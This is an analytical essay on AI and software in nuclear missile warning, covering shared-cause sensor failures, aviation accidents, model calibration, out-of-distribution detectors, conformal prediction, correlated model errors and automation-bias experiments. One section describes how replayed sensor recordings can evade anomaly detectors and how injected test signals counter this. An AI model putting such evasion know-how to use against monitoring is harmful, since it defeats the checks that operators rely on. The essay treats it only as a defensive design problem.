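If a radar fails to detect a satellite that should be overhead, the software should trust that radar less. It should also trust the other sensors less, because whatever disabled the radar may have affected them too. It can do this if it includes the shared cause as a separate variable.

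Suppose a disturbance could affect all three of a system's sensors, A, B and C. The numbers are again illustrative. The disturbance is present in one hour out of 1,000 and gives each sensor an 80 per cent chance of being impaired. Without it, each sensor has a 0.1 per cent chance of being impaired by a fault of its own.

Before any checks, the chance that B is impaired is about 0.18 per cent. Sensor A then fails a check that is never wrong. This could be A's own fault or the shared disturbance, and the two explanations are almost equally probable:

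chance of the disturbance = (0.001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.001) = 44 per cent

The chance that B is impaired is now 0.44 × 0.8 plus a tiny amount for B's own faults, or about 36 per cent. It has risen 200-fold although nobody has tested B. The same applies to C and any other sensor the disturbance can reach.

Outside data can then raise or lower the estimate. Suppose solar observatories detect 95 per cent of these disturbances and give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. A report that the Sun is quiet cuts the chance that B is impaired to about 3 per cent, while a report of a burst raises it to 79 per cent.

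The table shows how each step changes the value of B's reports. As in the earlier examples, a working sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. An impaired sensor here gives an alarm in one hour out of 100, whether or not there is an attack.

| What the software knows | Chance that B is impaired | An alarm from B multiplies the odds of attack by | Silence from B multiplies the odds of attack by |
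|---|---|---|---|
| No checks yet | 0.18% | 8,400 | 0.01 |
| A has failed its check | 36% | 180 | 0.36 |
| A has failed, and observatories report a quiet Sun | 3% | 2,300 | 0.04 |
| A has failed, and observatories report a burst | 79% | 27 | 0.79 |

As B's health becomes more doubtful, its alarm becomes weaker evidence of an attack and its silence becomes weaker evidence against one. A program that only made alarms harder to trigger during a solar storm would account for the first effect but not the second, so B's silence would give officers false reassurance.

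If B and C both sound an alarm, the software can't simply multiply their two values, because the disturbance may have affected both. It has to calculate the probability of the two alarms with the disturbance present and again with it absent, then average the results according to how probable the disturbance is:

P(both alarms) = P(disturbance) × P(B alarms and C alarms, with it) + P(no disturbance) × P(B alarms and C alarms, without it)

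The software calculates the probability of the sensor reports once assuming an attack and once assuming none, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. After A's failed check, alarms from B and C multiply the odds of attack by about 20,000. A program that ignored A's failure and treated B and C as independent would multiply the odds by about 70 million.

Jamming needs a separate variable from solar bursts, because an attack makes jamming more likely but doesn't affect the chance of a solar burst. If the software grouped them, it could treat an attacker's jamming as a harmless disturbance.

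### Why majority voting fails

Many safety systems avoid these calculations by voting. The software compares readings from three sensors and ignores any that is too far from the others. This works well when one sensor is faulty. But the method treats sensors that agree as working correctly, and sensors with the same fault can agree with each other.

The Airbus A320 has three vanes that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wings. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, so the flight computers normally intervene to prevent this. On 27 November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, while its crew was testing this protection, killing all seven people aboard.

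Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without properly covering the vanes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, whose account follows the official French report. Water got into at least two of the sensors and froze at about 32,000 feet. The two sensors stuck within half a degree of each other, at an angle normal for cruising. The monitoring software gave no warning because they had frozen at almost the same time and still agreed.

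The crew then slowed down at low altitude and waited for the computers to intervene, but they never did because the two frozen sensors still showed a safe angle. The third, working sensor set off the stall warning at 99 knots. By then the automatic trim had moved the tail surface fully towards nose-up, and the crew lost control when they applied full thrust. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

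Even with the sensors frozen, a cross-check against physics detected a fault that the vote had missed. The aircraft's computers estimated its weight in two ways, one using the angle of attack and the other using the take-off weight and the fuel burned. When the estimates disagreed, the crew received a message to check the weight, but Albright, quoting the official findings, notes that they didn't notice it. The message mentioned only the weight, so even a crew that noticed it would have had to work out that the vanes were the cause.

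"Outvoted" is a slightly loose term for what happened to the third sensor at Perpignan. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, describes the voting rule more clearly for a similar failure in an Airbus A321 on 5 November 2014. The flight computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. If they had not rejected the first two sensors, they used only those two in later calculations.

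In that case, the first two vanes froze as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The angle at which the protection activates gets smaller as an aircraft flies faster, and it eventually fell below the frozen reading. The computers then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute later, the computers rejected the third vane because it disagreed with the two frozen ones. The pilots regained level flight only by pulling back hard on the controls, and they had to keep pulling for most of the next hour.

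The same fault can hide a danger or cause a false warning, depending on what the aircraft does next. Adding more vanes would not necessarily help. By early 2013, all three vanes on an Airbus A330 had already become blocked during a climb, leaving no working sensor to expose the fault. A better check would have been looking for readings that stayed fixed while the aircraft's speed and altitude changed. At Perpignan, the two sensors had been stuck for about 40 minutes.

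### When the software finds the fault but doesn't explain it

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. A blocked probe can give a reading of 97 knots, for example, when the aircraft is flying at 272. The computers correctly detected that the speeds were inconsistent and stopped using them, and the autopilot disconnected.

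The crew's display listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of some flight protections, but not their cause, which was that the computers had rejected the speed measurements. The pilots realized on their own that they had lost reliable speed readings, but they never began the procedure for that failure. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, the aircraft climbed, and in less than a minute it was stalling.

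Two features of the display then made it hard to tell whether the system lacked valid data or had found nothing wrong. The first was the flight director, a pair of bars that shows pilots which way to steer. The bars disappeared when the computers lost valid speeds and came back automatically whenever two speeds agreed again. Pilots could reasonably take their return to mean that the guidance was sound, but by then the aircraft was in a condition the guidance was not designed for.

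The stall warning was worse because the computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid if all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. The vanes need enough airflow to work, so the rule was meant to prevent false warnings. But the aircraft was stalling so severely that its measured speeds fell below the limit, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he responded by raising the nose, and it stopped. It stopped only because the computers had no valid angle reading, but the pilot heard the same silence he would have heard if the aircraft weren't stalling.

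Confusing displays were only part of the cause. The crew had no training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, and they coordinated poorly after the autopilot disconnected. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. Even so, the accident shows that software that detects a bad input also has to report the fault itself, separately from its consequences, and keep it visible until someone has dealt with it.

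That last requirement can fail for ordinary reasons. In an incident investigated by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety agency, an aircraft's software detected wrong airspeeds and generated an alert for the pilots to compare their instruments. Higher-priority engine alerts pushed it off the screen. By the time the busy crew reached it, the airspeeds were normal and matched again, so the crew diagnosed the wrong fault. A solar burst may also end before an officer looks for it, so a warning system should keep a record of sensor health over the preceding minutes.

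### What happens to a learned model's confidence

The failures described so far involved fixed rules, which engineers can at least read. A machine-learning model derives its rules from past data, and its confidence is meaningful only when new data resemble the old. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 90 of every 100 tracks it scores at 90 per cent are real.

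Distribution shift, a change that makes current inputs unlike the data used for training or testing, can make a model's probabilities wrong even if it scores each track exactly as before. If a solar storm produced ten times as many false tracks as usual, all similar to the ordinary ones, tracks scored at 90 per cent would go from nine real ones for each false one to nine real ones for every ten false ones. The right probability would then be 47 per cent, but the model would still display 90.

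A storm could also change what tracks look like, and the size of the resulting error is much harder to predict. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted data. Calibration generally got worse as the distortion increased. Adjusting a model's confidence to fit ordinary data did little to preserve calibration under heavy distortion. Groups of separately trained models did best, though their calibration also got worse.

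Good test results may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will perform in a storm or an attack. Yin and colleagues trained their reactor model on simulated power reductions at four speeds, from 0.5 to 1 per cent of full power per minute. They tested whether it could generalise by using a reduction at 0.75 per cent, which lies between speeds in the training data. They used a simulator partly because real reactors rarely change power and so produce little data on it. The problem is worse for missile warning, because developers would have to simulate a nuclear attack, and the model would learn their assumptions about how a war starts.

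### Detecting unfamiliar data

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs that differ from a model's training data. One common type predicts what the sensors should report next and flags readings that are too far from the prediction. It needs only examples of normal operation, which is a major advantage when failures are rare.

Dahm, Theos and colleagues built a detector of false data for Purdue University's research reactor (*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, 2025). They trained a neural network on normal data from eight signals, then tested it with replay attacks, in which an intruder replaces live readings with old recordings. The detector identified the false data with more than 93 per cent accuracy and a false-positive rate below 1 per cent. It could also identify which signals were false and distinguish the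 attacks from ordinary operating problems.

These are good results for a reactor, but even this false-positive rate would be hard to accept in a warning system. A detector that ran one check a minute and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would raise about 14 false flags a day. These would be tolerable if they only prompted another health check, but much less so if each one made the system declare its sensors unreliable.

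The detector also can't catch false data that stay close to its predictions. Dahm and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because false readings that are nearly the same as the true ones won't cause much harm. That is reasonable for many reactor signals, but not for a warning sensor, which normally shows an empty sky. If an attacker replayed an hour of quiet data, every reading would match the prediction while missiles were in flight.

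Dahm and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that, in some control systems, a standard statistical detector eventually raises no more alarms during a replay attack than during normal operation. One remedy is to add a small, unpredictable signal to the live system and check that it comes back in the data, since an old recording won't contain it. Injected test targets could serve this purpose in missile warning if they appeared at random times, though an intruder with access downstream of the injection point might copy them into the false data.

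Detectors that estimate how probable an input is can give a reassuring score to a completely new kind of input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of objects such as dogs and trucks, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models rated the house numbers as more probable than the kind of photographs they had been trained on.

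The opposite error, treating unfamiliar data as false, is more serious for missile warning. A real nuclear attack would be unlike anything in the training data, so a good detector ought to flag it as unfamiliar. If the software then rejected the data as false, it would discard the attack it was built to report. An "unfamiliar" flag should lower confidence in the model's assessment, whether that is "attack" or "no attack".

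### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a popular way to express a model's uncertainty as a set of possible answers, such as "missile" or "missile or false track". It mathematically guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at least, say, 95 per cent of the time. It works with any model, however poor, because a poor model produces larger sets.

The method needs past tracks with known answers that the model didn't train on. Suppose there are 999. For each one, the software scores how badly the right answer fits, according to the model. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as a cut-off. For a new track, it keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new track is drawn from the same source as the old ones, the right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the software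 keeps it at least 95 per cent of the time.

The guarantee holds only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A solar storm breaks this condition, because the tracks after it starts differ systematically from those before. Statisticians can bound how far the guarantee weakens by using total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two sets of conditions. If the distance between ordinary and storm conditions is 0.3, the 95 per cent guarantee falls to 65 per cent. But nobody can measure that distance for a kind of storm that the system has never recorded.

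Even in stable conditions, the guarantee applies only to the average case, and missile warning has very few important cases. At the Space Force's ratio of 1,200 false alarms to every real event, a system that misclassified every real event but no false alarms would still be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

Developers can require a separate guarantee for each type of event, but they then need past examples of each. With a 95 per cent target, the method needs at least 19 examples of a type before it can rule that type out. Many missile launches have been recorded but no nuclear attacks, so a guarantee for attacks would force the software to include "attack" in every answer. Those answers would meet the guarantee but be useless to an officer.

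Newer versions adjust the cut-off as conditions change, usually by widening the sets after a run of mistakes. They suit a task such as forecasting electricity demand, where the right answer is known within hours and errors do little harm. A warning system can't rely on a run of mistakes about nuclear attacks to correct itself, so these methods may be useful for sorting routine tracks but can't certify a judgement that a nuclear attack is under way.

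### Why several models can make the same mistake

If one model is unreliable, taking a majority vote among several can reduce errors, but not below the rate at which all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. If all three are wrong together in 2 per cent of cases, and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority will be wrong about 2.3 per cent of the time.

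Software engineers found long before modern AI that separately built systems can fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran each of 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test inputs. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Most versions were more than 99.9 per cent reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent errors would have produced. On a few inputs, eight versions failed at once. The programmers had apparently found the same parts of the problem difficult.

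Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so the best models from different suppliers may be less independent than they appear.

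A model that sorts infrared tracks is very different from a language model, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't apply to it, but the reasons for shared errors probably do. Any models built for missile warning would have to learn from few launch records and similar simulations of an attack, and would receive the same live data. The software should treat their agreement as it treats agreement between exposed sensors, with a shared-cause variable for their common data. Developers could estimate how strongly the errors are linked by giving all the models the same corrupted inputs and counting how often they fail together.

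### Known causes or anything unfamiliar?

Software can handle untrustworthy inputs in two broad ways. It can list the known shared causes of error, such as solar bursts, jamming and test data, and calculate how each would affect the sensors. Or it can learn what normal data look like and flag anything else.

People can inspect a list of causes. An engineer can argue that the figure for solar bursts is too low, and an officer can see why the software has discounted a radar. But a cause missing from the list has, in effect, a probability of zero. The faulty chip of June 1980 would have been easy to leave out, because NORAD kept no records of such faults at the time. When an unlisted cause makes two sensors agree, the software will treat their agreement as strong evidence of an attack.

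The list can also fail when it includes the right cause but the software measures that cause badly. In November 2015, routine monitoring missed the danger because it measured solar noise at a different frequency from the one the radars used. In the worked example, a mistaken report of a quiet Sun would have cut the estimated chance that B was impaired from 36 to 3 per cent, when the true chance was about 79 per cent.

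A detector of unfamiliar data needs no list of what to look for and might well have flagged the random 2s of June 1980. It would probably have failed in November 1979, because the simulated attack would have closely resembled the exercises used to train it. The detector also doesn't identify why data is unfamiliar, so the same alert might mean a solar storm, a new type of rocket or the start of a war.

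The more promising design uses the list as its main structure and adds an "unknown shared cause" to it, so that the software would no longer treat unlisted causes as impossible. A flag from the detector would make the unknown cause more probable, and so reduce confidence in every sensor it might affect. Someone would still have to choose how probable an unknown cause is, with very little data, and the earlier two-sensor example showed how much such a choice can matter. No public source describes a missile-warning system that works this way.

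### Keeping a path around the AI

Neither design can detect every fault, and neither can detect a fault in the software's own output. Officers therefore need some sensor data that has not passed through the AI. In 1979 and 1980, officers identified false attack warnings by checking data that had bypassed NORAD's computers.

The A321 that left Bilbao in 2014 shows how much separate sensor readings can help when the software has drawn the wrong conclusion. A fault message on board pointed to the third angle sensor, the only one that was working. Engineers on the ground first suggested switching off the computer unit connected to it, which changed nothing. They then reviewed the separate readings from all three sensors, which the aircraft had sent them automatically, and realised that the two sensors that agreed were probably frozen. The crew switched off one of the units passing on a frozen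 reading, the false protection stopped, and the aircraft landed safely with all 109 people aboard.

It also shows the limits of raw data. The readings left the aircraft at 8:11, and the engineers' diagnosis reached the crew at 8:52. That took 41 minutes, longer than an ICBM's flight. Officers would need to know beforehand which few readings to check, and to practise checking them within a minute or two. The raw path also can't help if the sensors themselves are blind, since it carries the same bad data.

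To be useful, the path has to branch off before the AI receives the data and use separate computers and links. Its software should be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. It should carry the results of health checks and any tracks the AI would remove. It may cost money and give officers more to watch, and they will sometimes use it to overrule an AI that was right.

Designers also have to decide in advance which raw data people will need. Sensors on Air France 447 measured the angle of attack, and the valid readings stayed at or above 35 degrees throughout the final descent, far above the angle at which the wing stalls. No cockpit display showed the pilots this angle.

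## Do people follow a machine's warning when the data do not support it?

Sensor data that bypasses the AI is useful only if officers will believe it over the AI. Experiments on how people treat machine advice give mixed results. In one, an AI with a good record more than tripled the share of people who launched a nuclear strike that the evidence didn't support. In another, future officers followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. In a third, Israeli military personnel trusted a machine less than a human analyst. None of these experiments involved a professional warning crew or several sensors failing together.

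Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or relying on its lack of an alert, when other available evidence contradicts it. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission, such as an officer endorsing an AI's report of an attack although the raw satellite data show no launches. Failing to act because the machine raised no alert is an error of omission, such as an officer taking an empty screen to mean there is no attack when a health check shows that the radar can't detect one. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement.

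The word "available" matters in the first definition because an officer who follows an AI's wrong advice with no way to check it is not showing automation bias. The remedy for that mistake is better data rather than better training.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both kinds of error with simulated flights. They gave some participants an imperfect automated aid alongside instruments that were always right. These participants were more likely to miss events the aid failed to report than people who worked without it, and many followed its wrong instructions although the instruments contradicted them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.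 If an AI correctly sorted thousands of routine missile tracks a month, its operators would come to trust it in the same way.

### An experiment modelled on Petrov

The experiment closest to missile warning comes from Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983, where a machine reported danger but other evidence pointed the other way. Each participant faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first.

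One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data, though Tao had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI performed well all four times for one of the AI groups, but for the other it once gave an absurdly high risk for a plainly low-risk crisis.

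In the fifth crisis the indicators again suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people whose AI had been reliable so far, 31.4 per cent launched the strike, compared with 9.1 per cent of those who had seen their AI fail and 8.8 per cent of those without an AI.

Tao told participants that the AI had based its assessment only on the 25 indicators they could see. Its advice therefore added no information, which makes this a fairly clean case of automation bias. In a real command centre, an officer might reasonably defer to an AI that had analysed data the officer hadn't seen.

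The percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, of whom 11, 3 and 4 launched. With groups this small, the true difference between having a reliable AI and having none could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but the "three times" figure is uncertain.

Tao also lists more basic limits. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and the result comes from a single test scenario. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so people may defer to any confident adviser, human or machine. Participants chose whether to strike first based on a forecast, whereas Petrov had to judge whether missiles were already in the air.

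The effect could be larger or smaller in a real crisis. Senior leaders might be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, and anyone would presumably think harder with real lives at stake. But stress and overload tend to make people rely more on machines. People might also rely more on a real system because it might analyse thousands of indicators rather than 25, and they would have had months or years of good experience with it rather than four rounds.

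### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simpler task to a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, each with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

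In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. They changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing.

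The best-known result is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. They had a 25 per cent chance of doing so, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident.

That interpretation is plausible, but the curve includes every changed answer, even those where the adviser was right and the person had been wrong, so it doesn't measure automation bias directly. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at the top of the knowledge scale.

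### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often. (The article's text gives rates of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent and its tables give 14 and 23 per cent, but the ratio is similar.)

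To isolate automation bias, the study used only the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9 per cent. These figures understate how often people follow wrong advice, because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it in the statistical model was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

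The cadets also judged advisers by the right criterion, which was how well they had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. The civilians hardly distinguished between advisers.

Kahn and colleagues lean towards military training as the reason the cadets did better, but concede that they can't prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The cadets still did better after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and far more people have used AI since then. Knowledge of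 AI had no significant effect in this comparison, so it doesn't explain the difference. That counts somewhat against the curve in the larger survey.

The article also reports high algorithm aversion, with both groups rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is probably misleading. For civilians it comes from 1,592 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people did five each, 45 per cent of them with advice, or about 1,580 rounds). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the person was already right, the AI agreed, and the person kept the same answer. Those rounds don't show aversion, so the true rate could be much lower.

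### Military personnel who preferred a human source

The strongest evidence of aversion to AI advice comes from *Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a replica of an AI system used to select military targets. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the target.

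The abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, presents this as a challenge to "widespread fears of automation bias". It does challenge the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But it compares two sources of advice, and people can trust both too much. If soldiers approved 80 per cent of bad strikes recommended by officers and 60 per cent of those recommended by an AI, they would look averse to the AI while still following it most of the time when it was wrong.

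Preferring a human source is not always a mistake. It is algorithm aversion in the full sense only if the machine's advice is at least as good as the human's, and a soldier may have good reasons to doubt a new targeting system. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
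|---|---|---|---|
| Tao | 113 people, mostly without expertise | Launch decisions with and without an AI | 31.4% launched with a reliable AI, 8.8% without one |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Changed answers under different kinds of advice | 23% of answers changed, more in harder rounds |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | How often each group followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% of rounds for cadets, 9% for civilians |
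| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approval of strikes on an AI's or a human's intelligence | Less approval for the AI |

The first and last rows are compatible because they use different baselines. Tao compared having an AI adviser with having no adviser, while the Israeli study compared an AI adviser with a human one. If a human expert had persuaded 40 per cent of Tao's participants to launch, the same 31.4 per cent would count as automation bias under the first comparison and algorithm aversion under the second.

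The stakes also differed. People in the Israeli study became warier of the AI as the expected civilian harm rose, yet nearly a third of Tao's participants with a reliable AI launched a nuclear strike, which would cause far more harm. Expertise may explain this, because a soldier approving an imaginary strike can picture a real one better than a member of the public can. The survey format could also explain it, because participants' choices harm no one. For the same reason, all these launch and strike rates are poor guides to how often people would really act.

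Time pressure makes people rely more on the machine, though these experiments don't show how much more. The harder aircraft rounds combined shorter time limits with less visible aircraft, so the three or four extra percentage points could come from either. Tao gave everyone the same 105 seconds, so that experiment can't show the effect of time pressure.

Expertise affects more than how much people trust a machine. Hood (2023), in a study for the US National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI explained more of its recommendations, but people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Those who didn't consider themselves experts accepted more of the AI's recommendations when it presented them differently each time, though varied presentation is a poor reason to accept a recommendation.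 Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports a survey in which American officers also expressed doubts about working with machines, but their answers may not predict how they would respond to a warning with ten minutes left to act.

For missile warning, the most important difference between these studies is whether people could check the advice. In the Israeli study, more detail about the target removed the gap between AI and human sources. In the harder aircraft rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so people often couldn't tell whether the adviser was right, and following it was reasonable. Tao's participants could check everything, but many still followed the AI. They may not have had time to weigh 25 indicators properly, or they may have stopped trying once the AI had proved reliable.

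Whether people answer before or after seeing the advice could matter too. In the aircraft experiments people had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas Tao presented the AI's assessment along with the indicators. People are probably more inclined to defend an answer they have already given. A warning centre could easily copy the aircraft experiments by having one officer judge the raw data before seeing the AI's assessment, but none of the four studies compared the two orders.

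### Three cases outside the laboratory

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that should tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

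That practice makes the Patriot case a slightly awkward example of automation bias. If an organisation tells its crews to rely on the machine, a crew that does so is following orders. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that the fault in such cases lies with senior commanders rather than the operator. Training crews to be more sceptical would do little good if procedures still gave them no time or authority to act on their doubts.

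The opposite fault is to reject a machine's correct output. The usual example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own wrong judgement instead.

But the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. It seems more likely that they misread the machine's data because they already expected an attack than that they overruled its verdict. Either way, the crew had correct data in front of them and didn't use it. The same failure could occur with a separate path for raw sensor data.

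The third case happened this year. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed in September that a false intelligence report had circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest, according to *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (Raw Story, 2026), which summarises CNN's findings. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

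CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), so the details could change. American forces were preparing to intercept a ship, and China might have responded to a boarding in many ways short of war. The phrase "almost started a war", which also appears in a Jerusalem Post headline, therefore overstates the known facts.

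Still, the case shows a source of error that none of the experiments tested. Their participants saw the AI's advice directly and knew where it came from. In this case, the chatbot's answer became part of an intelligence report, and the people who planned the operation acted on that report. Once an analyst has turned a machine's guess into a finished document, readers will find it much harder to tell how much of the document came from a machine.

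A false report from a chatbot could affect missile warning even if no AI processed the sensor data. Under the Cold War rule that Bruce Blair described, alarming intelligence could count as one of the two indications NORAD needed for high confidence. If anything like that rule survives, the chatbot's report could count as one of them. It would also raise officers' prior estimate of how likely an attack is, which would make every later sensor alarm look more convincing.

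### Training with staged failures

Training with staged failures is the proposed remedy with the most direct evidence. In Tao's experiment, one bad assessment in four practice rounds reduced the launch rate from 31.4 to 9.1 per cent, almost the same as for people with no AI. Such training is inexpensive, and crews already train on simulated attacks.

The evidence still comes from one small experiment. The test came minutes after the staged failure, and nobody knows whether the effect would last through months of routine shifts in which the AI is right. The failure also closely resembled the test, since both times the AI reported great danger when the indicators showed little. Participants may have learned only that this AI exaggerates danger. If so, the lesson wouldn't protect them from an AI that wrongly reports that all is well.

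Staged failures may also teach crews to ignore real warnings. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research showing that people distrust a system after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. Tao's final crisis couldn't test for this problem, because rejecting the AI's advice was the right decision.

Suppose a crew accepts 90 per cent of an AI's correct warnings and 31 per cent of its false ones. The crew's acceptance of a warning then multiplies the odds that the attack is real by 0.90 ÷ 0.31, or about 2.9. If training cuts acceptance of false warnings to 9 per cent without changing acceptance of correct ones, the multiplier rises to 10, and the crew's judgement becomes much more informative. If training also cuts acceptance of correct warnings to 60 per cent, the multiplier is still higher than before training, at about 6.7, but the crew now rejects four in ten correct warnings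 instead of one in ten. An experiment that reports only how often people follow false warnings can't distinguish between these two outcomes.

Exercises should include surprising but correct warnings, false warnings, and attacks for which the AI gives no warning. They should also keep simulated data well away from live displays, because in November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a simulated attack as if it were real.

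The cadets relied more on an adviser when told it had been well tested. This is a sensible response, but the experiment does not show that the information made them more accurate. Chance decided whether each piece of advice was correct, so the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. In missile warning, telling officers only that the AI had passed extensive tests could even do harm during a solar storm if nobody had tested it in one. Officers would need to know which conditions the tests covered.

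The evidence for general education about AI is weaker. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, so a short introductory course might make things worse. In the Israeli study, showing people the data behind a recommendation made them more willing to approve the AI's strikes, which is an improvement only when the strikes are justified.

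### What no study has tested

No public study has tested how a professional warning crew responds to a machine whose sensors have failed together. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret. The published experiments differ from that situation in ways that adding participants wouldn't fix.

In Tao's experiment the AI was wrong but the 25 indicators were sound, so people could get the right answer by going back to the data. During a common-mode failure, the data may be wrong too. If a simulated attack has entered both the infrared and the radar feeds, an officer who doubts the AI and checks the raw tracks will find that they match its warning. A crew trained to distrust the AI and trust the sensors could become more confident that the attack is real than if it had never checked. The crew would need to ask what the two sensors have in common, and none of the staged failures so far has taught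 anyone to do that.

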